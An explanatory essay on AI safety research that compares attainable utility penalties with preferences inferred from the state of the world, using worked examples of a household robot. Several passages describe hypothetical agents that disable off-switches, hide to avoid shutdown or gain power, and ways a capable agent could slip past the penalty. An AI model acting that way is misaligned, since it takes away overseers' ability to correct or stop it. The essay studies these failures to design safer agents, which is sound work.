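# Do Attainable Utility Penalties Restrain Power-Seeking Better Than Preferences Inferred from the State of the World?

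## What is the claimed advantage, and what is it an advantage over?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting how much an artificial agent changes while it carries out a task. It subtracts a penalty from the agent's score, and the penalty grows as the agent becomes more or less able to pursue a range of other goals. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed it in 2018. He has argued that such a penalty discourages the agent from causing damage and from gaining power, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Another method, from 2019, is meant to avoid damage by inferring people's preferences from the state in which they left their surroundings, and it has no term for power.

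A household robot shows why damage and power need separate treatment. Suppose Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the robot will break it unless it takes a detour. A master key to every room hangs on a hook nearby, and the robot could take it along. Sparing the vase avoids a side effect, which is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the robot's instructions do not mention. Leaving the key on its hook shows restraint about power. Taking the key damages nothing, and the robot could hang it up again a minute later, but having it would let the robot do more, from dusting the study to locking Alice out of it. Alice, the door and the vase come from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), and the key is added here.

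### Decision processes and misspecified rewards

Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns or computes behaviour that earns a high numerical score. Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment (robot in the hall, vase whole, key on its hook)
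- a set of actions, such as a step in one of four directions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state
- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state and action
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its face value.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted reward that the agent would collect from there under the best possible policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same quantity on the condition that the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards:

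Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions. Both quantities exist for any reward function, including ones the robot was never given. Turner calls the optimal value for such a reward function its attainable utility. For example, breaking the vase lowers the attainable utility of displaying flowers, and taking the key raises that of dusting every room.

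AUP also needs a no-op, the action of doing nothing, to compare other actions against. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Turner explained that an idle agent can usually still do the right thing later, and people can correct it in the meantime. He conceded that some environments have no such action, such as one where the agent must always move forward along a branching path.

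The designer gives the agent a primary reward for its task, and this reward may be misspecified. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the purple door and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor γ of 0.996, the default in the AUP experiments in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). If the path through the vase takes three steps and the detour takes five, the direct route is worth about 0.988 and the detour about 0.980. The optimal policy therefore breaks the vase for a gain of 0.008. A better model of the world would not help, because the reward ignores vases even if the robot predicts the breakage perfectly. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes this as indifference to anything the designer left out. Turner and colleagues mention an early case from video games, in which an agent died on purpose before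 a level where points were initially harder to score.

The same arithmetic shows how a robot could take the key without anyone rewarding it for keys. Suppose the purple door is locked one time in ten, and fetching the key makes the trip five steps long. Without the key, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 0.988, or about 0.889. With the key, the trip is worth about 0.980, so the optimal policy fetches it. Fetching the key would also be optimal for many other tasks, for the same reason. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, states the version about power, which is that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it.

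### Two ways to avoid side effects

Under AUP, the designer keeps the imperfect primary reward and adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, or extra goals, which a computer may generate at random. For each possible action, the agent compares the utility it could attain on each auxiliary goal after that action with what it could attain after a no-op. The sizes of these differences, whether up or down, add up to a penalty, which the designer scales and subtracts from the primary reward. AUP penalizes the robot for breaking the vase because goals that involve the vase become harder, and for taking the key because goals in other rooms become easier. The designer doesn't have to list vases or keys in advance, and the auxiliary goals need not include the reward that the designer should have written.

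Shah and colleagues start from the fact that Alice lived in the house before the robot arrived. If a fragile vase is still whole in a room she has been walking through, she was probably taking care not to break it. The robot can therefore estimate a reward function that counts broken vases as bad, and combine it with the reward for reaching the door. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), makes the estimate by weighing the past behaviours that could have produced the observed state. It does not measure what the robot itself is able to do. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Someone must have built it, and so must have cared about it. The robot can also infer tasks. A basket full of apples beside an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked.

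The two research groups disagreed in 2019 about side effects, but neither group's paper compares the methods on power. Shah and colleagues objected that AUP discourages every irreversible effect, including those that people want. They made the same objection to relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Turner and colleagues pointed out that the inference method assumes a correct reward that is a weighted sum of features of the state, an assumption AUP does not need.

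### How power entered the case for AUP

Power was part of Turner's case from the start. In his 2018 post, he defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, and he wanted to penalize both actions that use up options and actions that enlarge them. He wrote that the penalty seemed to go a long way towards neutralizing the drives to self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Steve Omohundro had listed these in 2008 among the drives he expected in almost any goal-directed system.

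The support for this was uneven. On self-protection, Turner proved that the agent will not prevent its own shutdown if the scaled penalty for doing so exceeds what it could gain by staying on. He relied on informal reasoning for resources, and admitted that he could not treat self-improvement formally in his set-up. He also suggested that random auxiliary goals might be enough, because if power is useful for most goals, a change in power will affect how well the agent can achieve almost any selection of them. He compared AUP on instrumental convergence with relative reachability, which did not seem to him to impede it. The advantage he first claimed was therefore over another penalty, not over inferred preferences.

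The 2019 paper, revised in 2020, makes a different argument. Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a repeated game. Designers supply a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designers supply a better one when they see mistakes. The correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked something that the better reward requires. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment becomes less able to achieve many possible objectives, probably including the correct one. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one too.

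This argument explains the penalty for losing abilities. The paper justifies the penalty for gaining them by the designers' need to switch the agent off. Suppose the factory robot predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding would preserve abilities that it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on decreases alone would let it hide. The paper bears on the question to the extent that staying in operation is a form of power, but its reasoning doesn't involve money, keys or computing capacity. Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the paper he had no formal explanation of why preserving random goals should protect the right one, and that he began his later work on power partly to find out.

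The argument about power returned in 2020, in a series of posts called "Reframing Impact". *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) linked catastrophe to the pursuit of power, and the next post in the series built AUP on that link. The agent was now, in effect, instructed to make paperclips without gaining power.

Here Turner also separated the idea of AUP from any particular formula. In what he calls conceptual AUP, an agent receives its primary reward minus a scaled penalty for changing its power, in the intuitive sense of the word. He regarded this concept as a solution to the problem of measuring impact, but warned in the same post that a gap remained between the concept and its execution. A good argument for the concept therefore does not show that a sum over random auxiliary goals measures power, and a failure of that sum does not by itself refute the concept. In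 a paper that preceded these posts, Turner had already defined a formal measure, POWER, as a normalized average of optimal value over many reward functions.

In 2021 he told AXRP that he had become less excited about using impact penalties to make very capable systems safe, partly because competing developers would be tempted to loosen them. He has also added a notice to the posts warning that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as the specification of an agent's goal.

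### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The conjecture holds that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. A goal is aligned, in Turner's usage, if the policies that are optimal for it, and stay optimal as the agent gives more weight to the future, all do what people want. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. With the conjecture in place, the argument for AUP runs as follows:

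1. Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies, and the reason is that power helps the agent achieve those goals.
2. A sufficient penalty on gaining power removes the incentive to seek it.
3. So an agent with an unaligned goal and such a penalty will tend not to have a catastrophic optimal policy, even if its designers know nothing about human values.

Turner supports the opening premise, the conjecture, with two further judgements. The first is that people who still control their future can usually make it go reasonably well, so most human catastrophes involve a loss of control. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take control from people only when this helps it pursue its own goal. He grants exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, while a goal that directly values hurting people is catastrophic even if the agent never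 seeks power. An AI system that triggers a war by mismanaging a power grid would also be an exception. The conjecture covers a single capable system acting in the real world, not the dangers that arise when many parties deploy such systems.

The premise about incentives holds for conceptual AUP almost by definition, because the penalty is assumed to be "sufficient". For an actual formula, someone has to show that it holds. To argue that the agent would also be useful, Turner assumes that most realistic tasks have good policies that gain little power. If that is wrong, the penalized agent may be safe but do almost nothing.

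One reader pointed out that, as the conjecture is worded, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe and yet removing it might not prevent catastrophe, because something else could cause it instead. Similarly, people sent to the Moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but oxygen alone might not save them, since other things there would kill them. Turner's interpretation is stricter. Leaving aside goals that value harm, he holds that if an optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. The argument needs this stricter reading, which is harder to defend than a claim about what tends to happen.

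### Three claims that need different evidence

The view that AUP restrains power-seeking better than inferred preferences do combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

The most modest claim is that the penalty increases when the robot gains power. It should rise when the robot takes the key, and rise more if the key opens more doors. Anyone can calculate whether it does once they have chosen the auxiliary goals and the point of comparison. The claim would fail if, for example, every auxiliary goal concerned the hallway, because a key to the other rooms would then add almost nothing to the penalty.

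The claim that the penalty prevents capable agents from gaining power is much stronger. The penalty makes gaining power less rewarding but does not forbid it, and Turner has described the agent as trading its task score against power gained. In the locked-door example, the key adds about 0.091 to the expected reward, so a scaled penalty of 0.05 would not stop the robot from taking it, but a penalty of 0.1 would. A more capable agent might also find a way to get the use of the key without changing the auxiliary values. Showing that the formula penalizes ordinary key-taking does not rule this out.

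The comparison also depends on the claim that state-inferred preferences lack any such check. They certainly lack an explicit one, but the robot might infer from Alice's habit of leaving the key on its hook that the key belongs there. It might equally infer nothing about keys. Shah has written that he does not offer inferred preferences as a replacement for impact penalties, and that he aims to prevent some bad outcomes, not every catastrophe. If the method placed no limit on power, that would count against using it alone, but it would not contradict his claims for it.

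## How does the penalty come to charge for gains in power?

AUP charges for gains in power because its penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. In symbols, Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i, and the sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a rise of 2 counts the same as a fall of 2. The penalty for a no-op is always zero.

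Rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every auxiliary reward would leave the best behaviour for each goal unchanged, but it would double the penalty. The formula therefore divides the penalty by the agent's total ability under the no-op:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The reward that the agent actually maximizes is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the primary reward. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets the price of a change in ability. At zero, the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how far the designer thinks the primary reward might be misspecified, and their default is 0.67.

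Ending the episode, which is one run of the task, always reduces the agent's reward by exactly λ. The agent can then collect nothing more for any goal, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the fraction is 1. If reaching the purple door earns 1 and also ends the episode, the robot keeps 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting. With λ above 1, it would do better never to reach the door. No loss of ability can reduce the reward by more than λ in one step, because the auxiliary rewards are positive and their Q-values cannot fall below zero. The penalty for gains has no such limit, so an action that tripled every auxiliary value would subtract 2λ.

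Dividing by the scale cancels the effect of multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a constant, but not of adding a constant to them. If every auxiliary reward included a constant bonus at each step, the scale would grow while the differences stayed the same, so every action's penalty would shrink. A designer can avoid this by dividing instead by the penalty for a mild reference action. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) describes one that Turner suggested, in which a device uses a tiny amount of energy to make a single paperclip.

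The agent can learn Q-values for the auxiliary goals without pursuing those goals. After each step, the learning algorithm uses the same experience to update its estimate for every goal, adding the reward that the goal would have given to the discounted value of the best next action. Turner and colleagues prove that these estimates, and the AUP values that depend on them, converge with enough exploration.

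### A vase and a master key

Suppose Alice's robot has three auxiliary goals: displaying flowers, dusting rooms and fetching books. Alice is about to leave the house with the master key, so the robot must take it now or do without it. After a no-op, the robot could attain 4, 4 and 2 on the three goals, so the scale is their sum, 10.

| Action | Flowers | Dusting | Books | Penalty ÷ scale | Charge at λ = 0.67 | Charge if only decreases count |
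|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Take the key | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 |

Breaking the vase lowers one value by 3. Taking the key raises all three by 2, since the robot now has more rooms to dust, put flowers in and search for books. The penalty for taking the key is therefore twice as large, although taking it damages nothing. It applies whether or not the robot intends to dust any rooms, because a Q-value measures what the robot could do.

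On the earlier figures, the shortcut through the vase was worth 0.008 to the robot, and the key was worth 0.091 if the purple door might be locked. The penalties are larger, at 0.20 for breaking the vase and 0.40 for taking the key. But if the designer lowered λ to get more work out of the robot, the restraint on power would fail first. Ignoring any penalty for ending the episode, the robot would take the key once λ fell below about 0.15, but it would not break the vase until λ fell below about 0.03. The key has the larger penalty, but it is also much more useful for the task.

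The example depends on Alice taking the key away. If the key stayed on its hook, the robot could do nothing for one step and fetch it afterwards. The no-op values would then already include nearly all the benefit of the key, and the penalty would be almost zero.

The discount factor also affects what the penalty measures. When the factor is low, the auxiliary Q-values depend mostly on the robot's immediate surroundings, and Turner and colleagues found that the agent then received a substantial penalty just for moving. When the factor is near 1, the values depend more on what the robot can eventually do, which is closer to the ordinary idea of power.

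If power means average ability across the auxiliary goals, every gain in power produces a penalty. The penalty adds up the sizes of the changes in ability, whether they are gains or losses, so it is never smaller than the change in total ability. In the example, the key raises the total from 10 to 16, and the penalty is 6.

The penalty can also rise when the average stays the same. An action that left the robot with 1, 7 and 2 would keep the total at 10, but its penalty would be 6, the same as the key's. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims for agents that have limited impact and agents that do not seek power of their own accord. The AUP penalty serves both aims with a single number, which doesn't distinguish a gain in power from other changes in ability.

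A designer could instead try to measure the agent's control directly with empowerment, an older measure of the most information that the agent's actions could carry about the future state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show that a penalty on reductions in empowerment would miss some damage. If an agent replaced a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it might have as much control as before and so incur no penalty for the lost sushi. AUP compares abilities goal by goal, so a new ability to use a vase doesn't cancel the loss of an ability to serve sushi. Turner and colleagues also criticize empowerment for depending too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

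### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody minds if the agent becomes better able to pursue the correct goal. They penalize gains in power so that people can still correct the agent, which it would hinder by hiding to avoid shutdown, as the factory robot does.

The three auxiliary goals show how large the charge for avoiding shutdown can be. Suppose that if the robot does nothing, Alice is 50% likely to switch it off before it can act again. Its no-op values fall by half, to 2, 2 and 1. Disabling the off-switch would keep them at 4, 4 and 2. The penalty and the scale are both 5, so the charge is λ, or 0.67. If Alice is 80% likely to switch the robot off, the no-op values total only 2 and disabling the switch adds 8, so the charge is 4λ, or about 2.7. A rule that counted only decreases in these values would charge nothing in either case.

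Neither rule penalizes the robot for accepting the shutdown, because the shutdown is what follows from the no-op. But if the robot shuts itself down when Alice has no plan to switch it off, it receives a penalty of λ. Turner and colleagues wanted both results, so that the agent would accept shutdown but have no reason to cause it.

In a comment on Barnett's post, Turner made the more general point that an agent may be able to do the right thing even if people cannot make it do so. For example, a thief could easily return a stolen television, but that doesn't mean the owner can get him to.

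The argument from correction justifies penalizing gains that would help the agent resist people, but the formula penalizes every other gain too. A better duster and a key that lets the robot lock Alice out both raise the robot's attainable utilities, though only the key makes it harder to correct. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing increases as well as decreases can impede desirable changes more than penalizing decreases alone. For instance, if Alice's robot repaired a broken lift, the formula would penalize it for gaining better access to the upper floors.

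*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of methods for limiting an agent's effects, describes the incentive not to amass power or self-improve as a bonus of maintaining attainability. The penalty creates this incentive only if it counts increases in the agent's abilities, because an agent penalized only for decreases could amass any amount of power.

A later design, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), uses an extension of AUP to keep the agent's impact low, but protects the off-switch with separate terms for deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch. These terms rank above both low impact and the task, with weights that prevent a lower-ranking term from outweighing a higher one. Under AUP alone, a large enough task reward could still outweigh the penalty for disabling the switch.

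### Why random goals might detect power

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generate each auxiliary goal by assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and they use 30 such goals by default. Turner suggests that these goals would reflect a change in power, but that depends on whether the abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues start from everyday cases, such as a person who goes hiking and so can't reach the airport as quickly. They then ask whether the optimal values of many different reward functions are correlated in the same way.

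A few random goals may be enough to detect a gain in power. Suppose the robot can enter three rooms without the master key and six with it. Each random goal assigns every room a reward, which the robot receives for each step it spends there. The best policy is to go to the room with the highest reward that the robot can enter, and stay. Each of the six rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the key has a one-in-two chance of helping with a given goal. The chance that it helps with none of five random goals is 1 in 32, and with thirty goals it is about one in a billion.

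The size of the penalty is less reassuring, because it barely exceeds what the key is worth to the robot. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. If travel time is negligible, the key raises the average reward per step from 3/4 to 6/7, an increase of one seventh. At λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.096, and the key is worth 0.091 to the robot.

The penalty for gaining options also shrinks as the agent's options grow. Doubling the number of accessible rooms from n to 2n raises the average by a fraction of 1/(2n + 1). If an agent could already enter a hundred rooms, the penalty for access to another hundred would be only about 0.003. The gain is very likely to change how well the agent could achieve random goals of this kind, but only slightly once the agent has plenty of options. A primary reward that depended on one particular room among the new hundred could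 easily outweigh the penalty.

Turner and colleagues offer indirect evidence that attainable utilities are correlated. They argue that without any correlation, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled an instruction to avoid side effects, but five were enough in their tests. The tests took place in gridworlds, small environments made of squares, and mostly concerned damage and interference. They support the idea that random goals detect ordinary side effects, but provide little evidence about how well such goals would detect gains in money or computing capacity.

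Turner also proved in 2018 that if an action changes how well an agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it must change how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. This result covers all computable goals, so the other goal need not be among the thirty that a computer picks. The proof also gives no minimum size for the change. In his comment on Barnett's post, Turner said that introducing AUP in terms of all possible goals had been a mistake, because it distracted from the idea of an agent that neither gains nor loses power.

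When an agent can observe only part of its environment, Turner and colleagues suggest using a few goals related to the task. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. Once given a more ambitious task, the agent would be penalized for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment. With these goals, a gain in power would add to the penalty only if it helped with vases, cleaning or widgets.

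### Staying switched on as a measure of power

Turner has also proposed using a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent is active and 0 after it shuts down. Money, allies and a hiding place would all help the agent stay active, so they would raise the agent's attainable utility for this goal. He considered this attainable utility a good proxy for power, because the penalty would apply to accumulating resources as well as to resisting deactivation.

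With a discount factor of 0.996, a robot that is certain to stay on forever could collect 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. If Alice instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching it off at each step, it could collect about 200. If the master key would let the robot lock itself in a room where she could never reach it, taking the key would raise that value to 250, an increase of about a quarter. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for this increase would be about 0.17.

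If the key opened only the pantry and made the robot no safer, the charge would be zero, even though the robot could now do more. The survival goal measures how secure the agent is, so it is a proxy for power only to the extent that power brings security. It stops working for an agent that is already sure to stay on, because its value can't rise above 250. With random goals, there would probably be a charge for the pantry key, although it might be small.

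In a comment on Barnett's post, Turner suggests another possibility, using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. An agent that makes paperclips could then be penalized for becoming more or less able to make them.

### What counts as a gain depends on the baseline

Every version of the penalty needs a baseline, or point of comparison. The formula above compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline Turner and colleagues call stepwise inaction. They also consider using the agent's starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted.

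If the baseline is the starting state, an agent can be penalized for gains it didn't cause. Suppose Alice unlocks all the rooms during the afternoon. The robot can now do more than it could in the morning, so it is penalized at every step until it locks them again. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of behaviour interference. In their example, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt, and a hungry customer at the other end doesn't get to eat it.

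Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted removes this problem, because Alice would have unlocked the rooms anyway. But if the robot takes the master key, the penalty is 0.40 at every step for as long as it has the key. Turner and colleagues reject this baseline because of its effect on good deeds. A robot that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would keep being penalized for the difference it had made, so it might put the vase back and let it break. The same continuing penalty could help restrain power, though, since it would give the robot a reason to return the key.

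Under stepwise inaction, the robot incurs a charge of 0.40 only once, when it gets the key. At the next step, the no-op values already include the key, so keeping it adds no charge. Handing it back would reduce the robot's total ability from 16 to 10. That is a penalty of 6 on a scale of 16, which gives a charge of about 0.25. AUP in this form discourages an agent from acquiring power, but gives it no reason to surrender power it already has, and even charges it for doing so. A designer who gives an agent broad access at the start can't rely on the penalty to reduce that access later.

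Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what makes the environment suitable for the correct goal. For the starting state, it is the initial arrangement, and for permanent inaction, it is the processes already under way when the agent arrives. The assumption behind stepwise inaction is that these processes continue to adjust to the agent. They chose this baseline partly to allow for people's responses.

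Doing nothing is not always a neutral baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car will crash if the agent does nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. An agent can gain power without penalty in a similar way. If a trading program keeps buying assets by default, its no-op baseline already includes the growth of its holdings, and AUP penalizes only departures from that growth. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which also measures power as deviation from a default, has the same difficulty. It acknowledges that the modeller must still choose the default, and leaves the problem of a drifting default to future research.

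### Relative reachability with the same settings

Relative reachability, the earlier penalty that Turner criticized for not impeding instrumental convergence, is similar to AUP in most respects. It begins with a measure of how easily the agent can get from one state x to another state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ under any policy

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The result is 1 if the agent is already at y, and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ set to 1, the measure ignores distance and gives the probability that the agent can reach y at all. Krakovna and colleagues then compare the current state with the baseline state:

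Relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The "max" replaces any negative number with zero, so only states that have become harder to reach add to the penalty.

In the house with six rooms, three of them locked, there are twelve states, each defined by the robot's location and the condition of the vase. Without the key, the robot can reach six of them, since it can be in any of three rooms with the vase whole or broken. Breaking the vase makes three states unreachable, so with γᵣ at 1 the penalty is 3/12, or 0.25. Taking the key makes the other six states reachable, and the penalty is zero. If the measure used absolute differences, the penalty for taking the key would be 6/12, or 0.5.

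Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice between the decrease-only and absolute rules as separate from the choice of what to measure. Relative reachability could also count increases, and AUP could ignore them. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the work on both penalties, also presents the two rules as options for either penalty. This distinction can get lost, as when Barnett describes attainable utility as concerned with an average reduction but gives an AUP formula that counts changes in both directions.

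AUP can reproduce relative reachability if the designer uses one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and counts only decreases in attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent can't collect the reward for the same state twice in an episode.

Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and its use of absolute differences, and they expected that relative reachability with the same design choices would pass all five of their comparison tests. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support this explanation for shutdown. With the inaction baseline, agents under either penalty disabled the off-switch when the penalty counted only decreases, but left it alone when the penalty used absolute differences.

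Turner's criticism was therefore correct about relative reachability as its designers first defined it, but counting increases in reachability as well as decreases would largely answer it. The attainable utility penalty penalizes gains in power because it takes the absolute value of changes in an agent's abilities, and a designer could do the same in other penalties that compare those abilities with a baseline.

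Attainable utility still has some advantages over relative reachability. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which means a trillion values for an environment with a million states. AUP needs only a Q-function for each auxiliary goal. AUP can also account for negative rewards that reachability ignores. Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability treats a state one step away as easy to reach even if that step incurs a large negative reward. A resource that removed the negative reward would leave reachability unchanged but would raise the attainable utility of any auxiliary goal that included it.

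## How are preferences inferred from the state of an environment?

RLSP, the inference algorithm, estimates how much Alice cares about a vase, using the evidence that it is still intact after her time in the room. AUP and relative reachability, by contrast, penalize a robot for breaking the vase whether or not anyone wants it.

The robot can learn less about how Alice feels about carpets. Shah and colleagues note that it would find the same room whether or not she liked walking on them. A robot can infer only those preferences that have left traces in the environment, and these traces can be misleading. In the 2021 research paper behind AIhub's article, Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot could not easily tell from the mess how clean he would like the room to be.

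### Why doing nothing is usually safe

Shah and colleagues use the same idea to explain why impact penalties compare actions with a no-op. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. A penalty on change therefore protects much of what people want. Shah and colleagues object that it also discourages effects people want, such as using up a battery to keep a toy train running. A robot that knew which effects people cared about could avoid the bad ones and still produce the good ones.

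Lowering the penalty partly answers this complaint. If the primary reward includes points for a running train, a robot with a small enough penalty will still use the battery. The complaint is harder to answer if the designer forgot to include the train in the reward, because the robot then has a reason to leave the battery alone and none to use it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a model to calculate the value of what people have already done. The state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with high rewards near one square and low rewards near another. People have already moved the state towards the best square and continue to do so. Without any AI agent, the future is worth about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the state that people have already reached. A future unrelated to their preferences is worth 0 on average.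 Because the model assumes that people improve their surroundings, it illustrates how much an agent could undo but is not evidence that real surroundings are so well arranged.

RLSP infers preferences from what people have done to their environment, so it misses preferences that were satisfied without human effort. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, because people didn't put it there. They consider this a minor problem for household robots, but one that may become important for more capable systems.

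### From a single state to a reward function

RLSP describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. The researchers write these features by hand. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of them:

r(s; θ) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights, which the algorithm has to estimate. A weight of −3 on broken vases would subtract 3 points for each broken vase at every step.

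To do so, it needs a model of how Alice would behave for any given weights. People rarely act perfectly, so RLSP uses a model called maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. Alice chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now, as before, except that Alice continues to choose in this noisy way afterwards. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all the actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one action is worth 1 point more than another, Alice is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it, and if it is worth 5 points more, about 150 times as likely. She chooses almost at random between actions of nearly equal value.

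Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would use this model to find the weights that best explain a person's recorded behaviour. The robot has no such record and sees only the final state, s₀. RLSP therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Each τ is a possible sequence of states and actions over the T steps before the robot arrived, and the sum covers every sequence that ends in s₀.

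A small example shows how this produces a preference. Suppose Alice crossed the hall three times, and each time she could walk through the vase's spot or around it, with nothing else to choose between the routes. There are eight possible sequences of routes, and only one leaves the vase whole. To keep the sum simple, suppose a broken vase counts once, at the end, with weight θ. The probability of finding the vase whole is then

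p(whole | θ) = 1 / (1 + 7e^θ)

The probability is 1/8 if Alice is indifferent (θ = 0), about 0.74 if she dislikes broken vases (θ = −3), and less than 0.01 if she likes them (θ = +3). The intact vase is therefore much better evidence for a negative weight than for a positive one.

RLSP finds the best weights by gradient ascent, which means changing them step by step in the direction that makes s₀ more probable. For one possible past, in an environment without chance events, the gradient is

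(feature totals in that past) − (feature totals expected under the current weights)

When actions have uncertain results, another term corrects for chance. The algorithm averages these gradients over all possible pasts, weighting each by its probability given s₀ and the current estimate of θ. In the example, the only possible past contains no broken vase. With θ at 0, the probability of a broken vase under the model is 7/8, so the gradient is −7/8 and θ falls.

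The weight would keep falling without limit, because a more negative value always makes the intact vase slightly more probable. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, which assigns low probability to extreme weights. With a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the estimate in the example is about −2.8.

The number of possible pasts grows very quickly. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. RLSP uses dynamic programming to avoid listing them, calculating the totals for each state one time step at a time. It still has to go through every state, so it works only in small environments.

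### Adding the task

The inferred reward is not much use by itself. RLSP assumes that Alice's preferences led her to s₀, so it usually assigns s₀ the highest reward, and the robot can often do best by staying still. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward that the designer specified for the task:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

θ_Alice contains the inferred weights and θ_spec the specified ones. The λ in this formula works in the opposite direction from the λ in AUP. Raising it makes the robot concentrate on its task, whereas raising it in AUP makes the robot more cautious. On the earlier figures, the shortcut through the vase was worth 0.008 to the robot. With a weight of −2.8 on broken vases, the robot would take the shortcut only if λ were above about 350.

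The two sets of weights tend to conflict because Alice gives the robot a task when she wants something to change, while the inferred reward favours leaving things as they are. Shah and colleagues also tried using the specified weights as the centre of the prior, but this made little difference. They suggest that a better method might separate Alice's own task, such as going to the black door, from the conditions she respects while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then adopt only the conditions. AI coding agents face a similar conflict when they change existing software, and *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) measures whether the agent follows its own default, the existing code or the new instructions.

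### What the robot has to know beforehand

RLSP requires the transition function because, without it, the robot cannot distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. In Shah's example, a robot that doesn't know that dust settles on vases would conclude from a dusty vase that Alice wanted it dusty.

The choice of features matters just as much. If the reward could be any function of the state, the simplest explanation of s₀ would be that Alice wanted exactly s₀. A short list of features rules this out, but a designer who puts the number of broken vases on the list has already told the robot that broken vases might matter, so the robot has to infer only the sign and size of the weight. Relative reachability and AUP need no such list.

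RLSP also needs the number of steps for which Alice has been acting (T) and her state at the start. If the robot doesn't know that state, it can use a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible starting state.

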